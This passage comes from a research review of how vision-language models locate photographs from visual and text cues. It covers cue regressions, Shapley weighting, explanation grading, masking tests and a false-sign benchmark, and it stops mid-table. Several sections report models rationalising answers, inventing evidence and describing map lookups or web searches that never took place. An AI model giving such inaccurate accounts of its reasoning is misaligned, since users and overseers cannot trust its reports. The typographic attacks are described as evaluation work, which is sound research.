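Here x is a row of zeros and ones recording the labels, w holds a weight for each label, b is a constant and d is the distance error. The first equation is a logistic regression, in which a weight of 0.7 means the label roughly doubles the odds of naming the right city, compared with a reference label. The second is a ridge regression, which penalises large weights to keep them stable. For nearly every model, the weights were associated with better results for urban, outdoor scenes and landmarks, which is the main support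 for the researchers' conclusion about visual anchors.

The regressions predict success only modestly well. For o3 on street photographs, the logistic regression correctly predicted 71% of the time whether the model would name the right city. Always predicting failure would have been correct 58% of the time, since o3 named the right city for 42% of the photographs. For Llama 4, which named the right city for only 26% of the photographs, the regression did no better than always predicting failure (73% against 74%). Li, Yu and colleagues appear to mistake the 73% for Llama 4's own accuracy, and suggest that the model took shortcuts to achieve it.

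Some of the weights also rest on very few photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled only 2 of about 6,150 street photographs as indoor scenes, yet its "indoor" label received one of the large weights in the distance regression. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67% of images, compared with 41.77% for the other models, which leaves about 20 street photographs without a landmark for comparison. Its landmark weight was close to zero or negative, probably because it applied the label to ordinary buildings.

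Even a strong correlation would not show that a cue caused the answer. A photograph with a railway station in it probably shows the centre of a large city, which has plenty of shop signs and which the model has often seen in training. The model could do well on such photographs without using the station. It may also recognise the place before it identifies the landmark. Li, Yu and colleagues print an explanation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro names an apartment tower in Jakarta, from a photograph that also shows warning signs for the city's bus network. A model that had worked out the location from the signs could then name the tower and list it as a landmark. If it failed to work out the location, it could not name the tower, so named landmarks would correlate with correct answers even if they never contributed to one. To find out whether a cue matters, a researcher has to change only that cue,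 as Li, Yu and colleagues did in a separate experiment that masked text.

### Dividing the credit between cues

When several cues contribute to an answer, Shapley values are a standard way to divide the credit. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v be the quality of the answer when only some of the cues are available. With two cues, A and B, the value of A is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

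value of A = ½ [ v(A) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(A and B) − v(B) ]

Suppose the answer scores 0 with no cues, 0.6 with a sign alone, 0.4 with a roof alone and 0.8 with both. The sign adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after the roof, so its value is the average, 0.5. The roof adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after the sign, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the score with both cues. With more cues, each cue's value is the average of what it adds across every possible order.

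The values do not show how the cues worked together. The table compares this example with two extreme cases.

| Case | Score with A alone | Score with B alone | Score with both | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and roof that partly overlap | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Two signs that each name the town | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two cues that are useless apart | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

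Two redundant signs get the same Shapley values as two cues that work only in combination. A model that follows a single cue would do well with the redundant signs but fail with the other pair. Finding out whether a model combines cues therefore requires the score for each combination, because Shapley values average those scores together.

Qian and colleagues use Shapley values to weight the clues in their benchmark, EarthWhere. They collected 503 videos in which people work out where an image was taken. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the videos and proposed the key clues, and seven PhD students checked them against the footage. This produced 310 photographs with 861 verified clues, just under three each. To score a model's explanation, a judge model decides whether the explanation used each clue to narrow down the location, and must answer no if in doubt. The plain "thinking score" is the share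 of clues used, and the reweighted score is the sum of the Shapley weights of the clues used.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is given a written account of the reasoning, the clues, the correct answer and any hint, and it estimates v as how precise an answer each combination of clues would allow. The instructions set v to 0 for no clues and 1 for all of them. A clue's weight is thus a language model's estimate of how useful the clue should be. The researchers did not measure v directly by hiding the clues in every combination and checking the answers, so the weight is not evidence that another model's answer would change without the clue.

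The scores correlate only weakly with accuracy. Across the 16 model configurations that Qian and colleagues report, the correlation between the reweighted score and answer quality ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. Reweighting raised the correlation by 0.03 on average but lowered it in three configurations. With web search, GPT-5 placed 64% of one group of photographs within 1 km of the correct location, compared with 51% without it, while its thinking score fell from 0.52 to 0.35. Search may have replaced some of the clues, but the researchers also found that GPT-5 returned short summaries instead of its full reasoning, so the score partly measures how much of a model's reasoning its developer discloses.

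In the explanations Qian and colleagues examined, models often identified several clues correctly but missed a decisive one and gave the wrong answer. In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers added one to three verified clues to the prompt as text, and scores generally rose with the number of clues. This suggests that the clues are informative, but a clue supplied in the prompt may have more influence than one the model has to find in the image.

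### Right answers with wrong reasons

Talreja and colleagues graded models' explanations against those of their experts. A language model compares each point in a model's explanation with the expert's whole explanation and scores their similarity out of 100. The average of these scores is the precision. Recall reverses the comparison to measure how much of the expert's explanation the model covered, and the F1 score combines the two. The experts scored an average of 57 against one another. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44.

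Among the leading models, more accurate guesses did not come with better explanations. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 90% of the scenes and scored 40 for its explanations. GPT-4.1 named the right country for only 78%. Yang and Deng (2026) call the general problem "right-answer-wrong-logic" in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*. They try to fix it by giving a model written rules based on expert players' explanations, and use the GeoRC score to measure "faithfulness".

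The GeoRC score measures agreement with experts, not faithfulness. A model could get a low score for truthfully citing a cue that no expert mentioned, or a high score because it had learned to write like an expert, however it reached its answer. The experts' own score of 57 shows that honest explanations can differ considerably. They usually agreed on the country but often cited different evidence for it, as one would expect if photographs contain redundant cues.

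GeoRC also tests how easily a model can produce reasons from the answer alone. Talreja and colleagues gave a language model the city and country, but not the image, and asked it to write an explanation. These explanations scored 18, while two open-weight models that did see the images, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL, scored only 24 and 22. A list of cues can therefore look somewhat convincing even when it contains only things typical of the country.

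Talreja and colleagues describe many of the explanations as rationalisations of a conclusion the model had already reached. For a scene in Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post as proof that the scene was in Germany, although the same design occurs in both countries. For a scene in Ukraine, it named the correct country but reported that faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop seemed to spell the name of a nearby city, which the researchers give as an example of invented evidence. The models also tended to cite large features and overlook small ones that the experts used, such as distant snow poles and the striped ends of a bridge.

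In the Ukrainian example, Gemini's answer also described confirming the street on Google Maps, even though none of the models had access to any tools. According to the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), about 75% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's geolocation reasoning traces mention a web search that the researchers believe never took place. Zhang and Cheng's account of how Gemini reasons nevertheless includes a stage in which it calls Google Maps and Street View to check its hypothesis. If that stage comes from the model's own description, it may never have happened.

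Sometimes the stated reasons don't support the answer. In one output that Li, Yu and colleagues print, o3 describes a building that matches Philadelphia City Hall, down to the statue of William Penn on its tower. The photograph is from Philadelphia. o3 then says there is no readable signage, but cites English and Chinese text as a sign of Honolulu's Chinatown. It gives an address in Honolulu, about 7,900 km away, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. Anyone who tagged this explanation would record a recognised landmark, even though it did not determine the answer.

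### Changing the cues that a model names

A direct way to test whether a model used a cue it listed is to change the cue and ask again. The closest published experiment is in *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which develops a way to hide where photographs were taken before people post them. In the experiment, o3 listed the cues in 172 photographs of the kind people share on social media. An image editor then altered one cue in each photograph, and o3 guessed the location again.

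| Cue altered | o3 names the right city |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6% |
| Lowest-ranked cue | 20.6% |
| Random cue from the list | 16.3% |
| Top-ranked cue | 9.4% |

This looks like good evidence that o3 knows which cues matter to it. However, the ranking depends mostly on size:

score = 0.8 × (1 − share of the image) + 0.2 × relevance according to o3

Suppose a small sign takes up 5% of the image and o3 gives it a relevance of 0.2, while a building takes up 40% and gets the maximum relevance of 1. The sign scores 0.80 and the building 0.68, so the sign ranks higher despite its much lower stated relevance. Small cues in street photographs are often signs, which may matter more regardless of the relevance o3 gives them. Xu and colleagues also made three edits to each chosen cue, including ones that introduced false evidence, and kept whichever moved o3's guess furthest. Covering the top-ranked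 cue had much less effect. The results show that some listed cues influence the guess far more than others, but they don't show that o3's stated relevance identifies those cues. A cleaner test would rank cues by stated relevance alone, compare cues of similar size and apply the same edit to all of them.

A model's explanation can also change while its answer stays the same. One photograph in *GeoCloak* shows a shopping area in Columbus, Ohio, and the model's explanation began with the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci storefronts. After the Tiffany storefront was edited out, the model still answered Columbus but cited other features. A Bayesian observer with redundant cues would do this, and so would a model that relies on the strongest cue and switches to the next when that one is removed. A model that had recognised the place from something it never mentioned might also do this.

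A model's explanation may change when the picture changes and still not match what the model does. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested this with models that take images of a road, write out their reasoning and plan a path for the car. When the researchers removed an object from the scene, the models stopped mentioning it, but the path did not always match the new reasoning. Similarly, a geolocation model could stop citing a sign that has been removed, yet give an answer that does not follow from the cues it cites instead.

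Researchers can also look for the parts of an image that influence a model without asking it for reasons. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which pieces of a model's internal image representation affected its answers. The influential pieces often lay outside the part of the picture the question was about, so a correct answer about an object may depend on more than the pieces that cover it. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (Durrieu and Muller, 2026) starts with attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. It cuts the highlighted areas into object-like pieces, then deletes those pieces or shows them alone. On a three-country test, these pieces preserved more of the information behind the model's prediction than random crops covering a similar area. Attribution maps of this kind require access to a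 model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

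## Removing cues and showing only some of them

Removing a cue from a photograph tests whether a model can locate the photograph without it, and showing only that cue tests whether it is enough. A cue can be enough without being needed, as when two signs name the same town and the model can read either.

A thorough test of one photograph would go like this:

1. Ask the model to locate the original many times, and record how often it names each place.
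2. Remove one cue at a time and ask again.
3. Remove the cues in pairs.
4. Remove whole classes, such as all the text or all the plants.
5. Start again from an empty picture, and show each cue alone, then in pairs and small sets.

With ten cues, steps 2 and 3 take 55 edited images, while testing every combination takes 1,024. A method that needs fewer images is to keep deleting cues as long as the model's answer stays the same. This leaves a minimal sufficient set, from which no cue can be removed without changing the answer. If the set is a single street sign, the sign is decisive for that model, but if it is a roof, a road marking and three kinds of tree, the model can combine weak cues. The order of deletion matters because a photograph that contains all of these cues could be reduced to either set. A sign that is sufficient alone may still be only one of several cues the model uses when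 it sees the whole street.

### Why single removals mislead

Let L(A) be what the answer loses when cue A goes, and L(A and B) what it loses when both go. The redundancy of the pair is then

redundancy = L(A and B) − [ L(A) + L(B) ]

A positive value means that either cue can substitute for the other, so removing one at a time understates what the two contribute. A negative value means that the cues help only in combination, like the Portuguese text and left-hand traffic that together pointed to Mozambique.

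Suppose a photograph comes from one of two equally likely towns. Two signs each favour the true town by 6 bits, and the scenery favours it by 1 bit. The table gives the evidence lost, in bits, for three invented cases. In the second case, both signs belong to the same shop, so whichever one the observer reads second adds only 1 bit.

| How the observer uses the signs | Loss without one sign | Loss without both | Redundancy |
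|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the evidence; signs independent | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Adds the evidence; signs overlap | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Follows the strongest cue only | 0 | 5 | 5 |

So a positive redundancy, even in bits, does not show that a model combines cues, because the single-cue rule produces it too.

Accuracy is even less informative. In all three cases, the observer gives the true town a probability above 98% while at least one sign is visible and 67% when both are gone. Removing one sign lowers the probability by less than a percentage point and removing both lowers it by more than 30 points, so all three observers look alike. The first observer looks redundant only because 6 bits are already plenty for choosing between two towns.

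Weak cues make a better test. Each of two independent cues worth 1 bit gives 67% when shown alone. Shown together, they give 80% if the observer adds them and still 67% under the single-cue rule. A couple of hundred repeated answers would distinguish 80% from 67%.

### Covering one patch at a time

Geolocation researchers were removing parts of photographs well before chatbots could process images. *PlaNet* (2016) describes a neural network that assigned photographs to cells on a world map. To find which parts of a picture mattered, its developers covered one part at a time with a grey box and plotted the network's confidence in the true location for each position of the box. This single removal has the weakness just described. If two signs name the town, covering either one barely changes the confidence, so the plot shows both as unimportant.

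Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2021), in *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation*, measured kinds of object instead of patches. They took the 1,000 pixels that an attribution method rated most important to a prediction, and counted how many fell on each kind of object:

influence = (share of the top pixels on the object) / (share of the image it covers)

If buildings cover 20% of a photograph and contain 500 of the 1,000 pixels, their influence is 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. A value of 1 or less means little or no influence. Theiner and colleagues did not intend the score to identify one concept responsible for a prediction, and it would be a poor tool for that. To avoid noise, they ignored anything that covered less than 5% of the image, which excludes most street signs.

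### Masking the text

Text is the obvious kind of cue to remove from a street photograph, since most candidates for a decisive cue are text. Li, Yu and colleagues compared two models on photographs with and without visible text, including signs, shop names and license plates. They used their global street scenes and 2,929 photographs that visitors to American businesses and other places had uploaded to Google Maps. The last column converts the change in median error to bits, as 2 · log₂(error without text / error with text).

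| Photographs | Model | Right city, with text | Right city, without | Median error, with text | Median error, without | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global streets | o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 3.7 km | 186.9 km | 11.3 |
| Global streets | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 2.6 km | 110.6 km | 10.8 |
| US places | o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 192.3 km | 248.7 km | 0.7 |
| US places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 146.3 km | 167.1 km | 0.4 |

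On the street scenes, then, text accounts for about half of the correct cities. The loss of 11 bits overstates the effect on a typical photograph, because a median can jump when only a few guesses change. Suppose 52 of 100 guesses are 3 km off and 48 are 300 km off, so the median is 3 km. If four of the closer guesses become 300 km off, the median rises to 300 km, a loss of 13 bits, although the other 96 guesses have not changed.

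Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop on the American photographs to differences in the text. Street text around the world often names the city or helps identify the country by its language. A sign in Latvian, for example, rules out nearly every country. The American set has many indoor pictures and many chain stores, whose names appear all over the country, and a sign being in English doesn't help distinguish one state from another.

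The researchers' choice of photographs probably widened the gap, because they had removed street scenes with too little geographic information, citing a lack of signs as an example. The American photographs were also harder to begin with, so the models had fewer correct answers to lose. But without text, o3 kept 72% of its correct cities on the American photographs, compared with 52% on the global streets, so the lower starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap.

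A more basic doubt is whether the comparison used the same photographs with and without their text. Li, Yu and colleagues call it a controlled masking test, but they don't describe how they covered the text, and the scores are also what one would expect from two separate groups of photographs, one with text and one without. If 80% of the street scenes contained text, the weighted average of o3's two scores would be 42.1%, close to its actual score of 42.0% on the whole set. The same average could arise if the researchers masked only the photographs with text and the text-free ones happened to be about as hard as the masked ones. If the two groups contain different photographs, the drop also reflects other differences between streets with and without signs, such as being in a city centre.

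On either interpretation, o3 named the right city for about a quarter of the street scenes without readable text. The set covers 396 cities, so a random guess would be right about once in 400 tries. This shows that o3 can use cues other than text, but not whether it relied on one famous landmark or combined many weak cues, because Li, Yu and colleagues did not also remove the landmarks.

One of their examples shows how close a model can get with weak cues. The photograph shows a wooded footpath in Echternach, Luxembourg, with no readable text. o3 cited a green metal handrail, ivy on the tree trunks and a pastel stucco house, and chose Cochem, in Germany's Moselle valley, with a confidence of 2 out of 5. The country was wrong, but the guess was only about 69 km off, which amounts to some 13 bits of information about the location.

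### Masking within one country

Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, ran a clearer version of the test. They covered the key text by hand in 120 photographs of shopping and leisure districts in South Korea and compared seven models' guesses before and after. The average share of guesses within 20 km fell from 41% to 33%, a drop similar to the one for the American photographs. As in that test, all the locations were in one country. The prompt also told the models that they were experts on South Korea, so recognising Korean script did not help them.

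The edit affected some models much more than others. o3 placed 51 of the photographs within 20 km before the edit and 49 after it, while GPT-4o mini fell from 46 to 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 6 fewer within 20 km and 7 fewer within 1 km, where it had started with only 28. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary users can protect themselves with simple edits, which seems right for the smaller models and wrong for o3. Perhaps o3 made up for the missing text with other cues. It may also have read small print that the editors did not count as key.

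Accuracy after cues are removed should be compared with what a model would score without any cues. Wang and colleagues took a quarter of their photographs from Seoul, so a model that always answered Seoul would get at least 25% within 20 km. Some of the small models came close to doing that. GPT-4.1 nano placed 97% of the Seoul street views within 20 km but only 33% of the whole collection, so nearly three quarters of its successes came from Seoul. On the 120 edited photographs it scored 22%, less than if it had answered Seoul every time. The edits seem to have removed evidence and also moved some of its guesses away from Seoul, which was a good default.

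### Hiding the main clue

Luo and colleagues hid single cues in individual photographs. One photograph shows a lakeside church in Suzhou, China, with a stainless-steel cross. o3 correctly identified it as Dushu Lake Christian Church. The cross was the decisive cue, because when the researchers covered it with a digital overlay, o3 identified only the city, which it inferred from weaker cues in the broad water and the skyline.

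When they covered the main clue in another photograph, taken in Cleveland, Ohio, o3 still gave the correct position, citing the waterfront and some railway tracks. Xu and colleagues treat the same kind of recovery as a reason not to rely on masking for privacy.

Luo and colleagues say they saw the Suzhou pattern several times, but they describe individual cases and give no rate. The cases also don't isolate what the model gets from the picture itself, because the researchers used o3 in ChatGPT, where it can zoom in and search the web. A search for waterfront buildings beside a railway could replace the information lost when the clue was hidden.

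They also measured the effect of blurring location clues by hand. Judging from the percentages, the sample seems to have been about 20 photographs. The table shows the median error and the share of guesses within 564 m, the distance California's privacy law uses to define precise location.

| Model | Median error before | Median error after | Within 564 m before | Within 564 m after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
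| o3 | 0.24 km | 5.72 km | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.34 km | 3.74 km | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.03 km | 1.62 km | 50% | 25% |

After the blurring, the answers usually no longer named the exact site but still named the city, as in Suzhou. This fits the mixed position, in which a strong cue identifies the street and weaker cues are enough to identify a larger area. However, the sample is tiny, and the editors had to judge which cues to blur. If they missed a strong one, the remaining city-level answers could depend on it.

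### Removing plants, sky and layout

Only a few experiments remove anything other than text. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained versions of CLIP to sort street views into eight parts of Greater Los Angeles. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. One version reached 78% accuracy. The researchers then removed four classes of cue, one class at a time, and filled each gap from the surrounding pixels.

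Removing the vegetation changed 7.9% of that version's predictions, and removing the sky changed 5.7%. Removing vehicles changed only 1.9%, and removing text changed 1.8%. The low figure for text may reflect image resolution more than how the model uses cues, because CLIP receives each picture at 224 by 224 pixels, at which most street signs are illegible.

Cruder edits had much larger effects. Reducing the pictures to outlines lowered accuracy from 78% to 32%, and heavy blurring lowered it to 42%. Cutting each picture into small squares and shuffling them changed 43% of the predictions. Redundant cues would produce this pattern, with small losses when one class is removed and large losses when the whole picture is degraded. Confirming this would require removing all four classes together and comparing the loss with the sum of the separate losses. Lee and colleagues also did not remove roads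 or buildings, two of the most promising classes, because filling in such large areas could change the geometry of the scene.

The results may not transfer to chatbots locating photographs from anywhere in the world. More than half of the test pictures came from the same coordinates as a training picture, with the camera facing another way, so the model may have partly recognised places from its training data.

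### Showing a few cues, or adding one

Fewer studies do the reverse and show a model only some of the cues. Durrieu and Muller cut out object-like pieces of photographs and showed them alone, which comes close to searching for regions that are sufficient to locate a photograph, although they used a three-country classifier. A similar test of a chatbot would show it a sign cropped from a street photograph, then the street without the sign, then both.

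*Global Cross-Modal Geo-Localization* (2026) tests a model that matches written descriptions of ground-level scenes to satellite images. With the full description, the model ranked the right image first 57.9% of the time. When the researchers kept only the words for objects and removed those for colour, structure and texture, the figure fell to 10.9%. Removing the object words instead also caused a large drop. Neither class of words was enough alone, so this model was combining them. Of the three kinds of descriptive word, those for structure, such as the layout of a road, mattered most. However, this task differs from locating a photograph, and it leaves out street signs, the main candidates for a decisive cue.

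Wang and colleagues added a cue to complete photographs. They gave ten models all 1,080 of their Korean street views, first alone and then with a short caption written like a social media post. The captions either named the location or described the mood and the type of place without naming it.

A caption that named the place raised o3's share of guesses within 20 km from 38% to 96%, so it was nearly decisive at that scale. Vaguer captions raised the share to 45%. Under the single-cue rule, a vague caption would help only if it were the strongest cue. Six of the ten models improved at 20 km and four got worse.

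The gain for o3 is modest evidence that it combines cues. But the prompt changed along with the input, and the language model that wrote the captions had the true address, so even a caption with no place name could contain a hint. The four models that got worse may have given too much weight to phrases like "near a subway".

### What else an edit changes

**Masking a cue can also give the model information.** From a black bar across a shopfront, a model can infer that the shop had a sign, and perhaps that someone wanted to hide it. In the blurring test by Luo and colleagues, o3 gave a usable address for 95% of photographs before blurring and 75% after, while GPT-4.1 went from 100% to 70%. Error distances cover only the photographs that a model answers, so they can understate the effect of removing cues when refusals rise.

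Lee and colleagues controlled for the loss of area by also covering an equal number of random pixels. They also tested their shuffling on ordinary object recognition, where accuracy fell from 90% to 34%. An edit that makes everyday objects hard to recognise will hurt geolocation whichever cues the model relies on.

**Masking all text removes many cues at once.** A single shop sign can show a script, a language, a place name, a telephone code and a local style of lettering. If accuracy falls sharply when all the text is masked, the model may have lost one decisive street name or many weak cues that it was combining. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could cover only the place names, or replace the words with meaningless ones in the same script. Li, Liu and colleagues remove only selected pieces of text and use the result as the reference for their other edits.

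**An attempt to remove a cue may leave some of it in the photograph.** Luo and colleagues collected 46 photographs in which the clues to the location appear mainly in reflections, such as in windows and car doors. o3's median error on them was 4.7 km. In one, it identified the Century City district of Los Angeles from towers reflected in the curved sensor of a self-driving car. Someone who had cropped out the skyline would have missed this reflection and thought the cue was gone.

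**A damaged cue can become a false one.** Luo and colleagues added random noise to a photograph with signs for Edgewood and Norwood. At a medium noise level, o3 read them as "Englewood" and "Dogwood" and chose the wrong location. With more noise, it stopped relying on the text, used other clues and partly recovered. In the earlier example, blurring the Holland sign gradually removed its evidence, but a degraded sign can also mislead the model before it becomes unreadable. A researcher who tested only the medium level would therefore overestimate how much the model needed the sign.

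**Filling the gap left by an erased cue can add a new one.** Software that erases a sign has to replace it with something. Simple methods extend the surrounding pixels and leave a smear. Generative editors invent a plausible surface, such as a brick wall or a hedge, that may be typical of another country. A researcher can check for this by filling the same gap in several ways and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

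## Making the cues disagree: false signs in real scenes

A false sign reveals more about how a model uses signs than removing a real one does. When a researcher removes a sign and the model's answer gets worse, the new guess could be anywhere, so its position reveals little. If a street in Ohio carries a sign for Marseille, the scene supports one known place and the sign another, so the answer shows which one the model followed. A false sign can also produce the rare cases in which adding up the evidence and following the strongest cue give different answers.

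The method grew out of typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading word to an image. Li, Liu and colleagues trace these attacks to a 2021 finding by Goh and colleagues that the written name of a category could override what CLIP recognised in a picture. Later studies varied the word's font, colour and position, or made it look like a natural part of the scene. Most recorded only whether the model chose the right category or answer. In geolocation, a wrong answer also has a distance and a direction, and *SIGNPOST-Bench* (August 2026) measures both.

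### Five versions of each scene

The benchmark contains 5,111 scenes with readable text. About a third are photographs that people posted on the web, and the rest are street views from Google and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu. Li, Liu and colleagues prepared each scene as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chose up to three pieces of text. It gave priority to street signs, then to the names of cities and districts, then to shop names that hint at a location.
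2. For each piece, it wrote three replacements of about the same length. The compatible one had to be plausible in the same region or language. The unrelated one had to be in a different language or script, with no particular place in mind. The false one had to be a real place name from another continent.
3. An image editor erased the chosen text to make one version, and painted in the replacements to make three more. With the original, that gives five versions.
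4. A map service looked up the false place names, so that the false target had coordinates.

Twenty models from seven companies then estimated the location of all five versions of every scene. They were instructed to give only coordinates, with no written reasoning, and to guess if unsure.

The researchers use four measures. The accuracy score depends on the distance d, in kilometres, between the answer and the true location:

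score = 100 · e^(−0.005d)

An answer 25 km off scores 88, one 139 km off scores 50, and one 1,000 km off scores less than 1. Beyond that distance the score barely changes, so it can't distinguish a guess in the next country from one on another continent. The other measures can:

- **Error change** is the error on an edited version minus the error on the text-removed version of the same scene.
- **Target rate** is the share of answers to the false-text version that fall within 50 km of the false target.
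- **Movement toward the target** is the distance from the text-removed answer to the false target, minus the distance from the false-text answer to the same target.

In one street view, the editor changed "Lonsdale St" to "Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. With the text removed, Gemini 2.5 Flash had placed the scene within 41 km of its true location. With the false sign, it chose a point within 15 km of the Rue de Rivoli and 16,771 km from the true location, which counts toward the target rate. The error grew by 16,730 km, the answer moved almost as far toward the target, and the score fell from 81 to zero.

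### What the false text did

| Version | Mean score over 20 models | Mean error change from text-removed version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 | not reported |
| Compatible text | 44.4 | −379 km |
| Text removed | 37.7 | 0 |
| Unrelated text | 30.7 | +959 km |
| False text | 29.9 | +1,577 km |

All 20 models did worse with false text than with the original text. The median error rose from 282 km to 1,347 km, and the share of answers more than 2,500 km off rose from 12% to 32%. Still, half of the answers were within 750 km of the true location, compared with 72% for the original images, so the scene, or text the editor had left unchanged, often outweighed the false text. The target rate ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

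Removing text lowered the mean score by 9.4 points, and compatible text recovered about 70% of that loss. This suggests that much of a sign's value lies in its language and style rather than its exact words. But Flash-Lite usually had the true location when it wrote the replacements, so some may have been more helpful than the text they replaced. On Baidu street views, for example, Grok 4 scored 17 with the original text and 27 with the compatible text.

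The effects also depended on what the original text said. The table uses the three classes of scene text described earlier.

| Original text | Original score | Text removed | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, such as a global brand | 45.3 | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| Cultural, such as a local script | 47.3 | 38.4 | 30.1 |
| Place-specific, such as a street name | 59.7 | 45.4 | 34.5 |

Place-specific text helped most when it was true, and the score fell most when the editor replaced it with false text, by 25 points compared with 11 for portable text. Most of this difference came from losing the true text, which lowered the score by 14 points for place-specific text and 4 for portable text. The false text lowered it by a further 11 and 7 points, respectively. Li, Liu and colleagues read the larger drop as greater vulnerability to conflict, but it mainly reflects how much the true text had helped.

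### A few large jumps

On average, every model moved toward the false target, by between 343 km (Gemini 3 Flash) and 1,926 km (Claude Haiku 4.5). That could suggest that false text drags each answer some way across the map. But depending on the model, only 44.5% to 60.6% of answers moved closer to the target at all, and for most models the median movement was under 30 km. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mean of 907 km and a median of zero. If 10 answers in 100 jump 9,000 km and the other 90 stay where they were, the mean is 900 km, and something like this must have happened. (Grok 4 and two older Moonshot models are exceptions, with medians of 500 to 725 km.)

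Answers that followed the false text mostly landed within 50 km of the place it named, which also points to jumps. For scenes with place-specific text, the researchers widened the circle around that place from a 50 km radius to 500 km, making its area 100 times larger. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers inside the circle rose only from 8.5% to 11.7% in one collection of web photographs, and it did not rise at all on Google street views.

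Both main rules predict abrupt switches in the guessed location. Under the single-cue rule, the false name determines the answer where it is the strongest cue and has no effect elsewhere. A Bayesian observer, as in the Holland example, also switches outright once the name outweighs all the opposing evidence combined. Doubt about whether the sign belongs to the scene, as in the causal-inference rule, would only reduce the name's weight. Telling the rules apart would require photographs in which the false name is stronger than any single opposing cue but weaker than all of them combined. Li, Liu and colleagues did not measure the strength of the cues, so nobody can identify these photographs.

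The results count against take-the-best with text ranked first. A model following this rule would choose the false target almost whenever it could read the name, but no model chose it in more than about a fifth of cases. However, the target rate probably understates how often models followed text, because the replacements in one image can name places on different continents and the benchmark records only one target. On a removals truck in Virginia, the editor changed "Bekins" to "Bondi Removals" and "Isuzu" to "Tata Motors", so one false name suggests Sydney and the other India.

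All 20 models guessed locations near the false target more often for one collection of web photographs than for Google street views. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 20% of those web photographs and under 2% of the street views. A street view nearly always shows a road, buildings and some vegetation, whereas a web photograph may show little besides the sign. If that explains the gap, the rest of the scene makes the models less likely to follow a false sign. This could be because many weak cues add up, or because a richer scene is more likely to contain one strong cue.

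Models also sometimes followed false text when the scene had seemed sufficient to locate the photograph. In one photograph, the editor replaced the lettering "P.C. 602 S.F.P.C." with a French welcome to the port of Marseille, and added the name Sydney elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash had located the text-removed version to within 2 km, but with the false text it answered Marseille, as did nine other models. The models may have given text far too much weight. Alternatively, the earlier correct answer may have been a low-confidence guess at a familiar city, which a single place name could reasonably overturn. To tell which, someone would have to ask each model about the text-removed version many times and record how often it names the true city.

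### Why unrelated text does harm

Unrelated text lowered the score almost as much as a false place name did. An observer who reasons correctly should do about as well with text that gives no evidence about location as with no text. One possible explanation is that models give too much weight to any legible sign.

The instructions for writing the replacements suggest another reading. The unrelated text had to be in a different language or script from the original, so a shop in Ohio might get a sign in Thai. Thai lettering is strong evidence for Thailand, even if the words don't name a place. The unrelated version is therefore a second conflict test, in which the false cue points to a country or language region instead of a town. The change in mean error fits this reading, since unrelated text added about 60% as much error as a false place name did. The scores for the two versions are close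 partly because both kinds of text often push answers more than 1,000 km off, where the score is near zero.

A neutral version of the sign would use meaningless words in the original script, with the same lettering and length. If this also lowered the score below that of the version with the text removed, distraction would be the more likely explanation.

### Models that rely more on text

A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs does not determine how easily false text misleads it. The clearest comparison is between the 30-billion and 235-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL.

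| Model | Original | Text removed | False text | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 38.9 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 42.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.9% |

Without the text, the two models perform equally well. True text raises the larger model's score by 8.3 points and the smaller one's by 4.7, while false text lowers them by 9.0 and 5.2. Both effects are about 75% larger for the larger model. This would fit if both models got the same evidence from the scene and the larger one gave more weight to text. The larger model may also simply read more of the text.

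Li, Liu and colleagues count this as lower robustness, and rank the smaller model fourth of the 20 on that measure. But signs in ordinary photographs are almost always genuine, so an observer who has learned this should give them a lot of weight. Relying on signs gains the larger model 4 points on the originals, and is a mistake only where many signs are forged, as in this benchmark.

The researchers suggest that models may learn strong associations with place names from text during pretraining, and that later training may include few examples where words and scenery disagree. The benchmark does not test either idea directly.

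### Noticing the conflict

A model might follow a false sign because it never compares the sign with the scene. To test this, Li, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini to describe the visual evidence and the text evidence separately, state whether the two agreed, and then give a location. They also tried a defensive prompt meant to alert the models to possible conflicts.

| Model | Prompt | Reported the conflict | Score |
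|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate evidence | 14.2% | 38.3 |
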